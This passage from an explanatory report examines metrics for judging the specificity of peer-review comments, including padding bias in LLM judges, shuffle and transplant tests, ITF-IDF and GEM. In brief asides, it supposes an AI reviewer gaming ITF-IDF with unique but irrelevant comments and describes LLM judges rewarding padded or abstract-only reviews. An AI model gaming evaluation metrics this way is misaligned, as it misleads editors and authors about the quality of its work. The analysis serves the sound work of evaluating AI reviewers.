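The original reviews averaged 3.73 on a seven-point scale, and the padded versions averaged 4.29. If we pick one evaluator of each version of the same review at random, the padded version has a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly (95% confidence interval: 60% to 69%). If padding had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

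The 0.56-point gain from padding is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation in underlying review quality, which would lift an average review above about three-quarters of the others. The standard deviation, about 0.76 points, comes from a model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to their separate collection of 24,638 evaluations. The model divides each score into the review's underlying quality, the evaluator's strictness and chance.

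Evaluators also rated four separate criteria on five-point scales, and padding raised all of them:

| Criterion | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 0.37 |
| Support for the reviewer's judgments | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The effect on coverage is the easiest to explain, because a reviewer who writes out a multiple-choice answer about soundness has mentioned soundness, even if the sentence contains nothing new. The rises in constructiveness and support are more worrying, because those measures resemble actionability and verifiability, and the padding contained no new suggestions or evidence.

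The experiment used only ten reviews and nearly tripled their length, so it doesn't show what an extra 50 words would do. The evaluators had no stake in the result and may have read less carefully than an editor choosing reviewers for an award. They also rated whole reviews. This kind of padding would affect scores for individual comments less, because a program that splits a review into criticisms can discard a copied abstract before anyone rates it.

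Some review-level scores reward padding by design. In the formula of Kuznetsov and colleagues, length alone can contribute up to a sixth of the score. Comparing a scorer with human ratings may not reveal a bias toward length, because people also favor longer reviews, and a scorer with the same bias will agree with them more. Goldberg and colleagues later warned that this bias can distort evaluations of AI in peer review. AI reviews are often longer than human ones, so evaluators may prefer them partly for their length.

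*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) uses an LLM judge with four criteria much like Goldberg's and a fifth for conciseness. The conciseness score could offset some of the advantage of padding in the overall rating, but it wouldn't correct an inflated score for coverage or constructiveness.

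## Could the same comment be attached to another paper?

A reviewer can make a review longer or smoother without reading the paper any more closely, and either change can raise the review's score. A more direct way to find generic comments is to check whether they also fit a different paper. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this for whole reviews with a shuffle test, which pairs reviews with the wrong papers and measures how far their agreement with human reviewers falls.

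### The shuffle test

GPT-4 wrote feedback on 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. Liang and colleagues then measured how often it raised the same points as the papers' human reviewers:

1. **Extract the comments.** GPT-4 lists the criticisms in each AI and human review. Two of the authors checked 639 of these lists and found few mistakes (F1 of 0.968).
2. **Match them.** GPT-4 compares the list from one AI review with the list from one human review, pairs comments that make the same point, and rates each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. Liang and colleagues kept only pairs rated 7 or higher, because people often disagreed with the lower ones. Against human judgments of 12,035 pairs, the matching had an F1 of 0.824.
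3. **Calculate the overlap.** This is the share of the AI review's comments that have a match in the human review. If GPT-4 makes ten comments and the human reviewer made three of the same points, the overlap is 30%.
4. **Shuffle.** Each AI review gets a new partner, a human review of a different paper. For the journals, the other paper comes from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR, it is a random paper from the same year.
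5. **Match again** and compare the two overlaps.

| Papers | GPT-4 and a human, same paper | GPT-4 and a human, different papers | Two humans, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family | 30.85% | 0.43% | 28.58% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 35.25% |

These results are out of date, since the GPT-4 of 2023 could process only about the first half of a typical *Nature*-family paper and current models are far better. The reasoning behind the test still matters because anyone who repeats it will have to interpret the same kind of fall.

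### What the fall rules out

The overlap fell after shuffling, so GPT-4 did not write the same feedback for every paper. Liang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the feedback is specific to each paper, which the overlaps before and after shuffling cannot establish.

To see why, suppose a review mixes two kinds of comment. A generic comment has the same chance of matching a human reviewer's comment whichever paper the human reviewed, while a specific comment can only find a match on its own paper. The overlap that survives shuffling then comes from generic comments, and the overlap that disappears comes from specific ones. At ICLR, 39.23 − 3.91 = 35.32 points disappeared, so

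share of specific comments × chance that a specific comment finds a match = 0.353.

Many combinations satisfy this equation:

| Chance that a specific comment finds a match | Share of specific comments | Share of generic comments | Chance that a generic comment finds a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 65% | 6% |
| 60% | 59% | 41% | 10% |
| 40% | 88% | 12% | 33% |

Every row reproduces both of the ICLR overlaps, although generic comments are rare in one row and the majority in another. The top row is an extreme, since even two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper overlapped by only 35%. But its last figure, 6%, is quite plausible. A generic comment finds a match after shuffling only if the other paper's reviewer also made it, and reviewers leave out most of what they could say. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*,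 studied 298 NeurIPS papers that each had two independent committees. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that further reviewers would eventually raise. Common complaints will match more often than the average issue, but a request for more datasets can be true of the second paper and still go unmatched because its reviewer wrote about the proofs.

The calculation also assumes that a generic comment matches equally often before and after shuffling. But GPT-4 may have asked for more datasets mainly when a paper had few. Such a request would match more often before shuffling, even if it also applied to half the papers at the conference, so the share of widely applicable comments could be above 65%.

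In a survey of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, 14% found it more specific than many peer reviewers' comments, 17.3% found it about as specific, and 32.9% found it less specific than many reviewers' comments but more specific than some. One participant called the reasons for rejection "too vague and not domain specific". Feedback can contain vague comments like these and still show a large fall in overlap.

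### The matching rule can decide the result

Overlap also depends on how similar two comments must be to count as a match. Liu and colleagues sorted criticisms from human reviews, all written before ChatGPT, into categories of different sizes. With 50 categories, a typical one is as broad as "Are baselines and SOTA comparisons adequate?" (SOTA, or state of the art, means the best existing methods.) With 6,000, a category may cover experiments on three named datasets. They then measured how often a criticism in one review fell into a category that another review also raised:

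| Number of categories | ICLR 2022, same paper | ICLR 2022, different papers | NeurIPS 2021, same paper | NeurIPS 2021, different papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.9% | 27.2% | 22.1% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 28.8% | 15.9% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 13.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| 6,000 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

With 50 categories, 70% of the ICLR overlap remains when the reviews are attached to a different paper, which makes them look generic. With 6,000 categories, only 5% of the overlap remains for the same reviews.

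Some rules make a match between papers almost impossible. In their study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues count two criticisms as similar only if they make the same point about the same target. This works well for two reviews of one paper. But "Figure 3 lacks error bars" and the same complaint about another paper's Figure 5 have different targets, so a shuffle test with this rule would miss a reusable comment.

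A lenient rule has the opposite problem: it can give a vague comment the same credit as a precise one, even before any shuffling. For example, it can match "please add baselines" with another reviewer's request for gradient-boosted trees. *PaperCritic* (2026), which describes a method of training AI reviewers, uses a matching prompt in which the judge first rates how related two comments are, then decides which is more specific.

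### Results with current models

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), a study of how often reviewers repeat one another, includes the closest thing to a replication with current models. Four recent models each extracted criticisms from reviews and grouped the ones that described the same problem. The overlap was between 10.9% and 14.8% for reviews of the same paper, depending on the model, and between 0.4% and 1.0% for reviews of different papers.

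Gusev also tested sets of four reviews from four different ICLR papers. Their overlap was 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027, compared with 12.0% and 21.3% for reviews of the same paper. The overlap between papers was low in 2027 even though a detector flagged 62.7% of that year's reviews as written or edited by a language model.

Gusev compares submitted reviews with one another, whereas the shuffle test by Liang and colleagues compares one AI system's reviews with human ones. Gusev's grouping rule is also strict, and treats two different missing baselines as two different problems. Gusev uses the comparison between papers to check that the model doesn't merge unrelated criticisms, and it works well for that purpose. But it would show almost no overlap even if half the reviews said "please compare with X" and each named a different X.

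More direct comparisons suggest that AI reviews do have reusable parts. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) generated reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in those of fewer than 1%.

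These figures exaggerate how much of the advice is reusable, because a stock opening can lead to a specific question and the vectors also reflect style. But Baumann and colleagues also found whole questions that would suit any paper, such as how sensitive the method is. The shuffle test counts such a question as generic only if the other paper's human reviewer also asked it.

*Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025) also found related evidence for an older model, GPT-4o, whose reviews covered more similar sets of topics from paper to paper than human reviews did. Covering the same topics is weaker evidence than making the same comments, because a reviewer can discuss the baselines of every paper and say something different each time.

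### A transplant test for single comments

The weakness of the shuffle test is that it uses another reviewer's comments as a stand-in for what is true of the other paper. A transplant test would look at the paper itself. The design below is a proposal without a published trial:

1. Choose several papers similar to the one the comment was written for.
2. Give a reader the unchanged comment and one of the papers. Include the original paper among them, and don't tell the reader which one it is.
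3. Ask whether the comment is true of that paper, and whether it is relevant, meaning that the paper's authors would have reason to act on it.
4. Count the comment as fitting a paper only if both answers are yes.
5. Report the share of comparison papers that it fits, which we can call the transplant rate.

The reader has to judge whether a comment would be relevant to the other paper, as well as true of it, because complaints about omissions are true of nearly every paper. A reviewer might say that a forecasting paper fails to cite a certain study of gradient-boosted trees, but most papers on medieval history don't cite that study either. If the reader checked only whether the comment was true, this precise complaint would look like the most generic one in the review.

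Checking each comment against its original paper as well helps catch errors. The earlier Table 9 comment, which criticises a table that doesn't exist, may fit none of the comparison papers and so get a transplant rate of 0%. But it doesn't fit its own paper either, so the low rate isn't evidence of quality.

Now suppose that the forecasting paper uses data from Denmark and reports one training run. Its reviewer writes three comments:

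- **The Table 2 comment**, which asks for gradient-boosted trees because the table has only linear regression and a seasonal average.
- **The Denmark comment:** "The evaluation covers only Denmark. Please test the method in other countries."
- **The single-run comment:** "All results come from one training run, so the improvement could be chance. Please repeat the training with five random seeds and report the spread." (A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.)

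Here are four invented comparison papers:

| Paper | What it forecasts | Baselines | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Electricity demand in Spain | Linear regression and a seasonal average, in Table 3 | 1 |
| B | Electricity prices in Denmark | Eight, including gradient-boosted trees | 1 |
| C | Gas demand in Italy | Three, without gradient-boosted trees | 1 |
| D | Wind power in six countries | Ten, including gradient-boosted trees | 5 |

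The reader sees each comment unchanged, then with the names, numbers and topic words removed. For example, the Denmark comment becomes "The evaluation covers only one place. Please test the method in others."

| Comment | Fits unchanged | Fits with names and topic words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Table 2 comment | None (0%) | A (25%) |
| Denmark comment | B (25%) | A, B and C (75%) |
| Single-run comment | A, B and C (75%) | A, B and C (75%) |

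Paper A has the same gap that the Table 2 comment describes, but in Table 3, so the comment is false for Paper A unless the table number is changed. The Denmark comment looks fairly specific only because it names the country. A reviewer could use it for any study of one place by changing the name.

Of the published tests that resemble parts of this design, the closest is a control by Liu and colleagues, which tested whether a language model, Grok 4.5, could check criticisms against papers. They took 25 sentences from papers and, for each one, wrote a complaint that the paper omitted that content. The model had to reject the complaint for the original paper and accept it for an unrelated one. It was right in 48 of 50 cases.

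That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate a transplant test, since checking a review's ten comments against 20 other papers would otherwise take 200 human judgments. But the complaints were artificial, the second paper was unrelated, and the model judged only whether the complaints were true. Noticing that paper A's gap is in Table 3, or deciding whether the gap matters, is harder. Someone would need to compare the model's answers with those of people who had read similar papers.

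Other published methods work on whole reviews. In their survey of AI reviewing, Wu and colleagues describe the SEA system's "mismatch score", which predicts how inconsistent a review is with a given paper. None of the main evaluation methods they list moves a single comment to another paper.

### Choosing the comparison papers

The transplant rate is only as meaningful as the set of papers used to calculate it. Even the unchanged Denmark comment would score 0% on four papers about protein folding. The Table 2 comment could score 100% if all four papers were by the forecasting paper's authors and used the same data and baselines.

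In the shuffle test, the *Nature*-family overlap fell much further than the ICLR overlap, perhaps partly because the shuffled *Nature*-family papers were less alike. Two papers in one journal's "biological sciences" category may have nothing else in common, whereas two random ICLR papers are both about machine learning and probably both have baselines and datasets that reviewers can criticize.

In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) describe a useful way to choose comparison papers, although they built it for a different purpose. They tested whether an anonymous review could reveal which submission its reviewer had written, so they needed plausible wrong answers. They converted titles and abstracts into vectors with a model called SPECTER2, grouped the papers into eight research areas, and took candidates from the same area and period. They excluded papers that might also be right answers, which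 left a median of 414 candidates per review.

In a transplant test, a comment may correctly fit a second paper if that paper is an earlier version of the first or a close follow-up by the same team. The papers' dates and types also matter. A request to compare with this year's best model makes no sense for a paper from 2022, and a comment about running an experiment only once is irrelevant to a paper that only proves theorems. Sorting papers into eight broad areas would be too coarse to control for these differences, so a tester could take the papers with the nearest vectors and then check that they used similar methods.

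It would help to report how often comments also fit two groups of other papers, such as the 20 most similar papers and 20 random ones from the same conference. A comment that fits the similar papers but not the random ones probably reflects a habit of that subfield, while one that fits both groups is generic beyond that subfield.

Four papers are enough to give an example, but too few to measure how often a comment fits other papers. If a comment fits three out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers it fits runs from about 30% to 95%. If it fits 15 out of 20, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

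### How much to remove

Researchers already remove specific details when they want to compare texts by something other than topic. Liu and colleagues strip numbers, symbols and the names of rare methods from criticisms before sorting them into categories. Wang and Luo replace citations, formulas, numbers and technical terms with placeholders before comparing writing styles.

Removing too little leaves templates undetected. Gusev's instructions for labelling criticisms have this problem. A criticism is specific if it names a concrete element of the paper, and not specific if a reviewer could paste it into most reviews in the field. The Denmark comment arguably meets both conditions, because it names the dataset but is easy to reuse with another country. Two models gave the same label to 89.7% of criticisms, but that agreement doesn't show which half of the definition they applied.

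Removing too much detail makes any comment generic. The Table 2 comment could shrink to "a table lacks a strong method" and then to "the comparison is incomplete", which fits most papers. There is no natural place to stop, so the paper should report results for both the unchanged and stripped versions, along with the rule for stripping. A large gap between them, as with the Denmark comment, shows that the comment seemed specific mostly because of the names in it.

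### Criticisms that fit many papers because the flaw is common

The single-run comment has the highest transplant rate in the example when the comments are unchanged, but it may be the most useful of the three. It is true, it gives a reason, and the paper's authors know what to do about it. It fits papers A, B and C because they have the same flaw. An editor who deleted every comment with a transplant rate above 50% would remove it and keep the Table 9 comment.

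Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that common criticisms are worth raising. They turned the recurring criticisms in old NeurIPS reviews into a checklist of 100 generic questions, and a language model gave answers specific to each paper. Twenty people then ranked two sets of three papers, one set with the completed checklist and one without it. Their order disagreed with the NeurIPS ranking for 22% of pairs when they had the checklist and 48% when they didn't. The study covered only six papers, but the gap is large.

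So the transplant rate should not be a penalty by itself. It would be better to check whether a comment stops fitting when the flaw is absent. The single-run comment doesn't fit paper D, which reports five runs, and it would stop fitting the forecasting paper if that paper reported repeated training runs. "More experiments would strengthen the paper" fits all four papers, and would still fit after any number of new experiments. Another proposal is to transplant each comment to a revised version of its own paper, which could tell these two kinds of comment apart.

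We can test whether an AI reviewer's comment depends on the paper by giving the reviewer 100 papers that report one training run and 100 similar papers that report several, then counting how often it criticizes a paper for reporting only one run. If it makes this comment on 60 papers in the first group and 3 in the second, the comment is common because the flaw is common. If the counts are 60 and 55, the reviewer makes the comment almost regardless of how many runs a paper reports, and the 60 criticisms in the first group are correct mostly by luck.

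## Can repetition or shared information reveal a generic review?

A transplant test requires someone to compare every comment with many other papers. Two published methods avoid that work by using almost nothing but the reviews. ITF-IDF measures how often a reviewer's sentences recur in reviews of other papers. GEM measures how much a review helps a language model predict what a second reviewer wrote about the same paper. Both methods are practical to run on thousands of reviews, but they can be badly wrong about a single comment.

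### Counting repeated sentences

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, adapted ITF-IDF from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that set one document apart from the rest. It scores a set of reviews, usually one model's reviews of several papers:

ITF-IDF = (1/m) × Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) × Σᵢ [log(nⱼ / Oᵢⱼ) × log(m / Rᵢⱼ)]

- *m* is the number of reviews in the set, one per paper.
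- *nⱼ* is the number of segments in review *j*. Here a segment is a sentence.
- *Oᵢⱼ* is a soft count of how often segment *i* occurs in its own review. It adds up the segment's similarity to every segment in that review, itself included, and leaves out similarities below a threshold *t*.
- *Rᵢⱼ* is a soft count of the reviews that contain the segment. For each review in the set, it takes the similarity of the closest segment, leaves it out if it is below *t*, and adds up the rest. The segment's own review always contributes 1.

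A model called SentenceBERT calculates the similarities, which are near 0 for unrelated sentences and 1 for identical ones. Du and colleagues set *t* to 0.5. The first logarithm shrinks when a reviewer repeats a point within one review, and the second shrinks when the point also appears in reviews of other papers.

Suppose a model reviews the forecasting paper and three others, and writes four sentences about each, so *m* and every *nⱼ* are 4. Here are two of its sentences about the forecasting paper:

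| Sentence | Closest matches in the other three reviews | O | R | log(4/O) × log(4/R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More experiments would strengthen the paper." | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.39 × 0.16 = 0.23 |
| "Table 2 compares the method only with linear regression and a seasonal average." | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 × 1.39 = 1.92 |

The first sentence loses nearly all of its score because the model wrote something similar about all four papers. If the model also restated the Table 2 sentence later in the same review, with a similarity of 0.9, O would rise to 1.9 and the product would fall from 1.92 to 1.03.

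### Human reviews were less repetitive

Du and colleagues had three models from 2024 review the same 20 papers on natural language processing. To get the human score, they picked one human review per paper at random, repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

| Reviewer | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.04 | 8.45 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus | 4.09 | 7.61 | 9.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 3.82 | 6.67 | 8.57 |
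| GPT-4 | 3.34 | 6.46 | 8.42 |

The order is the same at every threshold, but the size of the gap changes. At 0.99, where only near-copies count as repeats, Claude Opus comes close to the human reviewers. Most of its shortfall at 0.5 therefore comes from sentences that are similar but not near-copies. Some of these presumably make the same complaint in different words, while others may only be about related topics.

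The human reviewers also had an advantage unrelated to how closely they read. Their 20 reviews came from up to 20 people with different writing habits, while each model generated all its reviews from one prompt. A person who reviewed all 20 papers would also reuse some favourite phrases, so a fairer comparison would include such reviewers.

The repetition did expose a real fault in one place, the section on clarity. Scores dropped sharply there because the models praised the writing of every paper, including the 15% that the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer had agreed were hard to follow.

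### The same formula on 993 papers

*AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI research skills, applied ITF-IDF to lists of weaknesses for 993 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers scored 7.69, GPT-4o 5.95, o3-mini 5.85 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.91. The five open models scored between 0.98 and 2.60. Humans again scored higher than the models in this much larger sample, but GPT scored higher than Claude, reversing their order in the earlier study.

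The two sets of scores are on different scales. A segment that never recurs scores log *n* × log *m*, so the maximum score rises with the number of papers, *m*. Log *m* is 3.0 for 20 papers and 6.9 for 993. The maximum also rises with the number of weaknesses in the list, *n*. It is almost twice as high for twenty different weaknesses as for five, and a list with only one weakness always scores 0, regardless of its quality. Lou and colleagues fed each paper to the models in pieces and merged the answers, which tends to produce long lists. They also kept repeated points in the human reviews, which they note slightly lowers the human score. Both choices would favour the models, which makes the human lead more convincing.

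Their printed formula has no threshold, but they probably used one. Without a threshold, R grows in proportion to the number of papers, so adding papers hardly changes log(*m*/R). When Du and colleagues set the threshold *t* to 0, their human score was only 1.22, and a larger sample seems unlikely to have raised that to 7.69. It would be worth asking for the code before reusing the metric.

A list can also cover a paper well and still score badly on ITF-IDF. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o covered about the same share of the human reviewers' points (56.0% and 55.5% on a similarity-based measure), but their ITF-IDF scores were two points apart.

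### Rare comments need not be relevant

The ITF-IDF formula doesn't use the paper under review, so GPT-4's score would stay the same if someone attached all 20 of its reviews to the wrong papers.

An irrelevant comment can therefore score very well if it is unusual enough. Suppose the model, reviewing the forecasting paper, had asked how medieval monasteries stored their candles. Because no other review contains anything similar, the request would score 1.92, the same as the Table 2 sentence and the invented Table 9 comment. A model told to maximise ITF-IDF could fill its reviews with irrelevant comments, provided it never repeated them.

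Good advice can get a high transplant rate or a low ITF-IDF score because it addresses a common flaw, such as reporting only one training run.

Later studies mostly use ITF-IDF alongside other measures. *TreeReview* (2025) applies it to lists of separate feedback comments, and *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) describes a variant that scores a single sentence by its rarity in a set of reference reviews. *EGTR-Review* (2026) keeps the original formula but adds an LLM judge, human ratings and a check of whether evidence in the paper supports each comment.

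### Why the shuffle test gave GPT-4 a better result

Du and colleagues found GPT-4's reviews generic using ITF-IDF, which compares GPT-4's comments with one another. The shuffle test by Liang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, because GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers almost disappeared when its reviews were assigned to the wrong papers. Both findings can be right, since the shuffle test compares GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers rather than with its own.

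Suppose GPT-4 writes ten comments on every paper. Six are stock requests, such as tests in more languages, and four are about the paper at hand. Human reviewers make two of those four points and rarely make the stock requests. The reviews then look specific on the shuffle test, because their overlap with the human reviews is about 20% for the right paper and about 0% for the wrong one, but generic on ITF-IDF, because the same six comments appear in every review.

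GPT-4's stock comments may well have been of a kind that people rarely write. The most common fault that Du and colleagues' experts found in AI reviews was a request outside the paper's scope. One of their examples is a comment that a method built on pretrained models might not work in fields that have none, which could be said of most papers in the area.

The two studies also measured different text. Liang and colleagues extracted only criticisms, while Du and colleagues scored every sentence, including the praise for clear writing. The shuffle test therefore left out some of the text that made GPT-4 look generic.

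The shuffle test suggests that GPT-4's feedback contained some points specific to an author's paper, but ITF-IDF suggests that the author had to pick them out of a good deal of boilerplate.

### Predicting another reviewer's comments

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, bring relevance back in through a second reviewer. A review scores well on their metric, GEM, if reading it makes another reviewer's review of the same paper easier to predict. GEM is an estimate of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. It takes four steps:

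1. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews as short lines that begin with phrases like "The reviewer criticizes".
2. Llama 3.1, an open language model, works through the second review piece by piece and calculates how probable it is.
3. Llama does this again with the first review in its prompt.
4. The score is the gain in log probability.

In symbols, with *x* for the review being scored and *y* for the second reviewer's review:

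GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

For example, suppose *y* contains the line "The reviewer criticizes the weak baselines". Llama gives this line a probability of 2% at first, and 12% once its input includes a review with the Table 2 comment. The line adds log(0.12/0.02) = 1.79 to the score.

A reviewer who submits the same text for every paper should score about 0, because unchanging text carries no information about a particular paper. Polishing or padding a review shouldn't raise its score, because under a theorem called the data-processing inequality, rewriting a review without going back to the paper cannot increase its true mutual information with another review. But GEM only estimates mutual information, and the estimate can rise when the true value doesn't.

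The rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o in step 1 exclude details of the paper's content, such as its topic, methods and findings. This stops a reviewer from gaining points by naming the topic, but it also deletes most of what makes a comment specific. "The number of baselines is small", the Table 2 comment and the Table 9 comment could all end up as a line about weak baselines. GEM therefore tests whether a reviewer's judgments suit the paper, but gives no credit for an anchor or an exact instruction.

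### Subtracting what the abstract reveals

A reviewer who has read only the abstract can still guess some of what others will write. If the abstract reports a comparison with two simple methods, a complaint about baselines is a safe bet. GEM would reward that guess. GEM-S puts the abstract, *a*, into Llama's prompt both times, so that the review gets credit only for what it adds:

GEM-S(x, y) = log P(y | x, a) − log P(y | a)

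In the example, suppose the abstract alone raises the probability of the baselines line from 2% to 8%, and adding the review raises it to 12%. The GEM-S score is then log(0.12/0.08) = 0.41, compared with 1.79 for GEM. A review that repeats only what anyone could infer from the abstract leaves the probability at 8%, so its GEM-S score is 0.

Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting both the abstract and a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. In their benchmark of AI reviewers, GPT-4o's average fell from 20.08 on GEM to 7.62 with the abstract subtracted and 2.82 with both subtracted. Claude 3 Opus fell from 25.77 to 11.52 and then 5.89. Several models scored higher than the human reviewers on the first two measures, but the human reviewers scored highest on the third. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models were good at finding limitations the authors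 had already admitted, which people often don't repeat. These are 2024 models, but any reviewer can repeat limitations already stated in a paper.

### Tests with damaged and padded reviews

To test the metric, Xu and colleagues took 300 ICLR 2023 papers with three human reviews each. They scored one review against the other two, changed it, and scored it again. For comparison, they used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, which read the full paper and gave the review a single score from 0 to 10 based on understanding, coverage, support and constructiveness.

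The table gives standardised differences, meaning the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The score should fall after the first three changes, which remove information, and shouldn't rise after the last three, which add none.

| Change to the review | LLM judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every second sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete them and fill the gaps with empty sentences | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
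| Replace the review with one written from the abstract alone | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Add meaningless text | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

Deleting sentences had the largest effect on the judge, but adding filler to restore the length and flow removed about two-thirds of that effect. The effect seems to have come more from the lost length and flow than from the missing content.

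GPT-4o's failure on abstract-only reviews is more serious. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote these without seeing the methods or results, yet GPT-4o, which was given the whole paper, preferred them to reviews by people who had presumably read it. AI phrasing probably explains only part of this preference, since rephrasing real reviews raised GPT-4o's scores by much less. Claude was also told to give at least four reasons to accept and four to reject, each with detailed arguments, so the fake reviews were probably more thorough in form than the real ones.

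GEM-S scores real reviews higher than abstract-only reviews on average, but it does not reliably tell them apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.566 means that GEM-S would rank a random real review above a random abstract-only review about 66% of the time. For GEM the figure is 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Differences of this size are large enough to compare two AI reviewers over 300 papers, but far too small to justify accusing an individual reviewer of not reading the paper.

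Xu and colleagues also compared the scores with an instructor's grades (A, B or C) for about 180 peer reviews that students in a machine learning class had written about one another's project proposals. The LLM judge had the highest Spearman correlation with the grades, at 0.537, followed by GEM-S at 0.479, GEM at 0.431 and a version of GEM without the rewriting step at 0.300. However, the students had read the proposals, so the comparison did not reveal that the judge would overrate reviews by someone who hadn't.

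### What GEM depends on

GEM needs human reviews to compare with. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o had written all the reference reviews, GPT-4o would unfairly get the top score. This is now a practical problem because many conference reviewers write or edit their reviews with a language model. A generic AI reviewer might look well informed because the reviewer it is compared with used the same model.

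The choice of model also matters more at some steps than others. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion one kept the AI reviewers in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). But when a Llama model replaced GPT-4o for the rewriting, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.274, and both padding and one kind of rephrasing now raised the score. The robustness shown in the table therefore depends partly on GPT-4o. *PromptNCE* (2026) points out that GEM also needs a model's probabilities for each piece of text, which many commercial models don't provide.

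GEM also gives one number for a whole review, so an editor can't see which comments earned it. Even if someone removed comments one at a time to find out, a second reviewer is a poor guide to the value of a single comment, as the forecasting paper shows:

| Comment | Effect on ITF-IDF | Likely effect on GEM |
|---|---|---|
| "More experiments would strengthen the paper" | Small | Small |
| The request about monastery candles | Large | None |
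| A fatal error in the data that only this reviewer noticed | Large | None |
| The Table 2 comment, if the second reviewer also criticises the baselines | Large | Large |

The request about candles and the comment about the fatal error score the same on both measures, so combining the scores wouldn't separate them. The fatal error is a realistic case because reviewers leave out most of what they could say, so a correct comment will often have no match in another review.

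### A shuffle test for every review

Two years later, most of the same team retested GEM on ICLR 2026 reviews in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). GEM no longer gave abstract-only reviews significantly lower scores, and rephrasing now raised scores slightly (+0.07). The new rephrasing instructions let the model reorganise the review, which may have made it easier to match. Scores also rose when a model rewrote reviews to be more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. Those rewrites can't all have been more informative, so the AI rewriting itself probably raised the scores.

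LLM judges still did much worse than GEM. Manipulation raised GEM's scores in 7 of 30 tests on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It raised the scores given by four LLM judges in 18 to 26 of the tests, depending on the judge. None of the four gave lower scores to the abstract-only reviews of ICLR papers.

The new study also introduces a metric that works much like a shuffle test for a single review. A language model splits the second reviewer's review into separate statements, then decides for each one whether the review being scored supports it. It does the same with reviews of unrelated papers. The score is a simple difference:

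score = share of statements supported, same paper − share of statements supported, other papers

A review that supports four in ten statements about its own paper and one in ten about other papers scores 0.3. A review that supports four in ten of both scores 0, because its agreement with the second reviewer comes entirely from points that fit any paper.

None of the 30 manipulations raised this score significantly. A noisy metric can also pass such a test, so sensitivity to lost information matters too. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) had earlier proposed a version that asks a model only whether two whole texts come from the same source. It also passed all 30 manipulation tests, but it missed 15 of 37 cases of removed or corrupted information. The statement-level version missed 3, none of them in peer reviews, and it gave abstract-only reviews lower scores.

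It agrees less consistently with human graders, though. On two sets of student peer reviews, its correlations with the grades were 0.201 and 0.468, compared with 0.460 and 0.475 for GEM. The best LLM judge reached 0.539 and 0.631.

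## Are specific comments more often correct?

A comment can be unusual, tied to one paper and repeated by a second reviewer, and still be wrong, so someone has to check it against the paper. A high specificity score would be more useful if it made that check less necessary.

There is good reason to expect specific comments to be correct more often, because a reviewer who names the two baselines in Table 2 has probably looked at the table. But each added detail is another thing the reviewer could get wrong. If a reviewer gets each detail right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a comment with three details will be entirely correct 86% of the time (0.95³).

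Both effects can occur at once. Suppose careful reviewers put three details in each comment and get each detail right 98% of the time, while careless reviewers include one detail and get it right 90% of the time. The three-detail comments are entirely correct about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the one-detail comments. An editor could trust the more specific comments more, but asking either group for extra detail would produce more mistakes.

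Vague comments are also hard to refute. "The comparison is incomplete" is true of almost any comparison, so a generous rater will call it correct, but a strict rater may not, because the comment makes no definite claim. A study's result therefore depends partly on its rule for scoring such comments.

### What 45 scientists found

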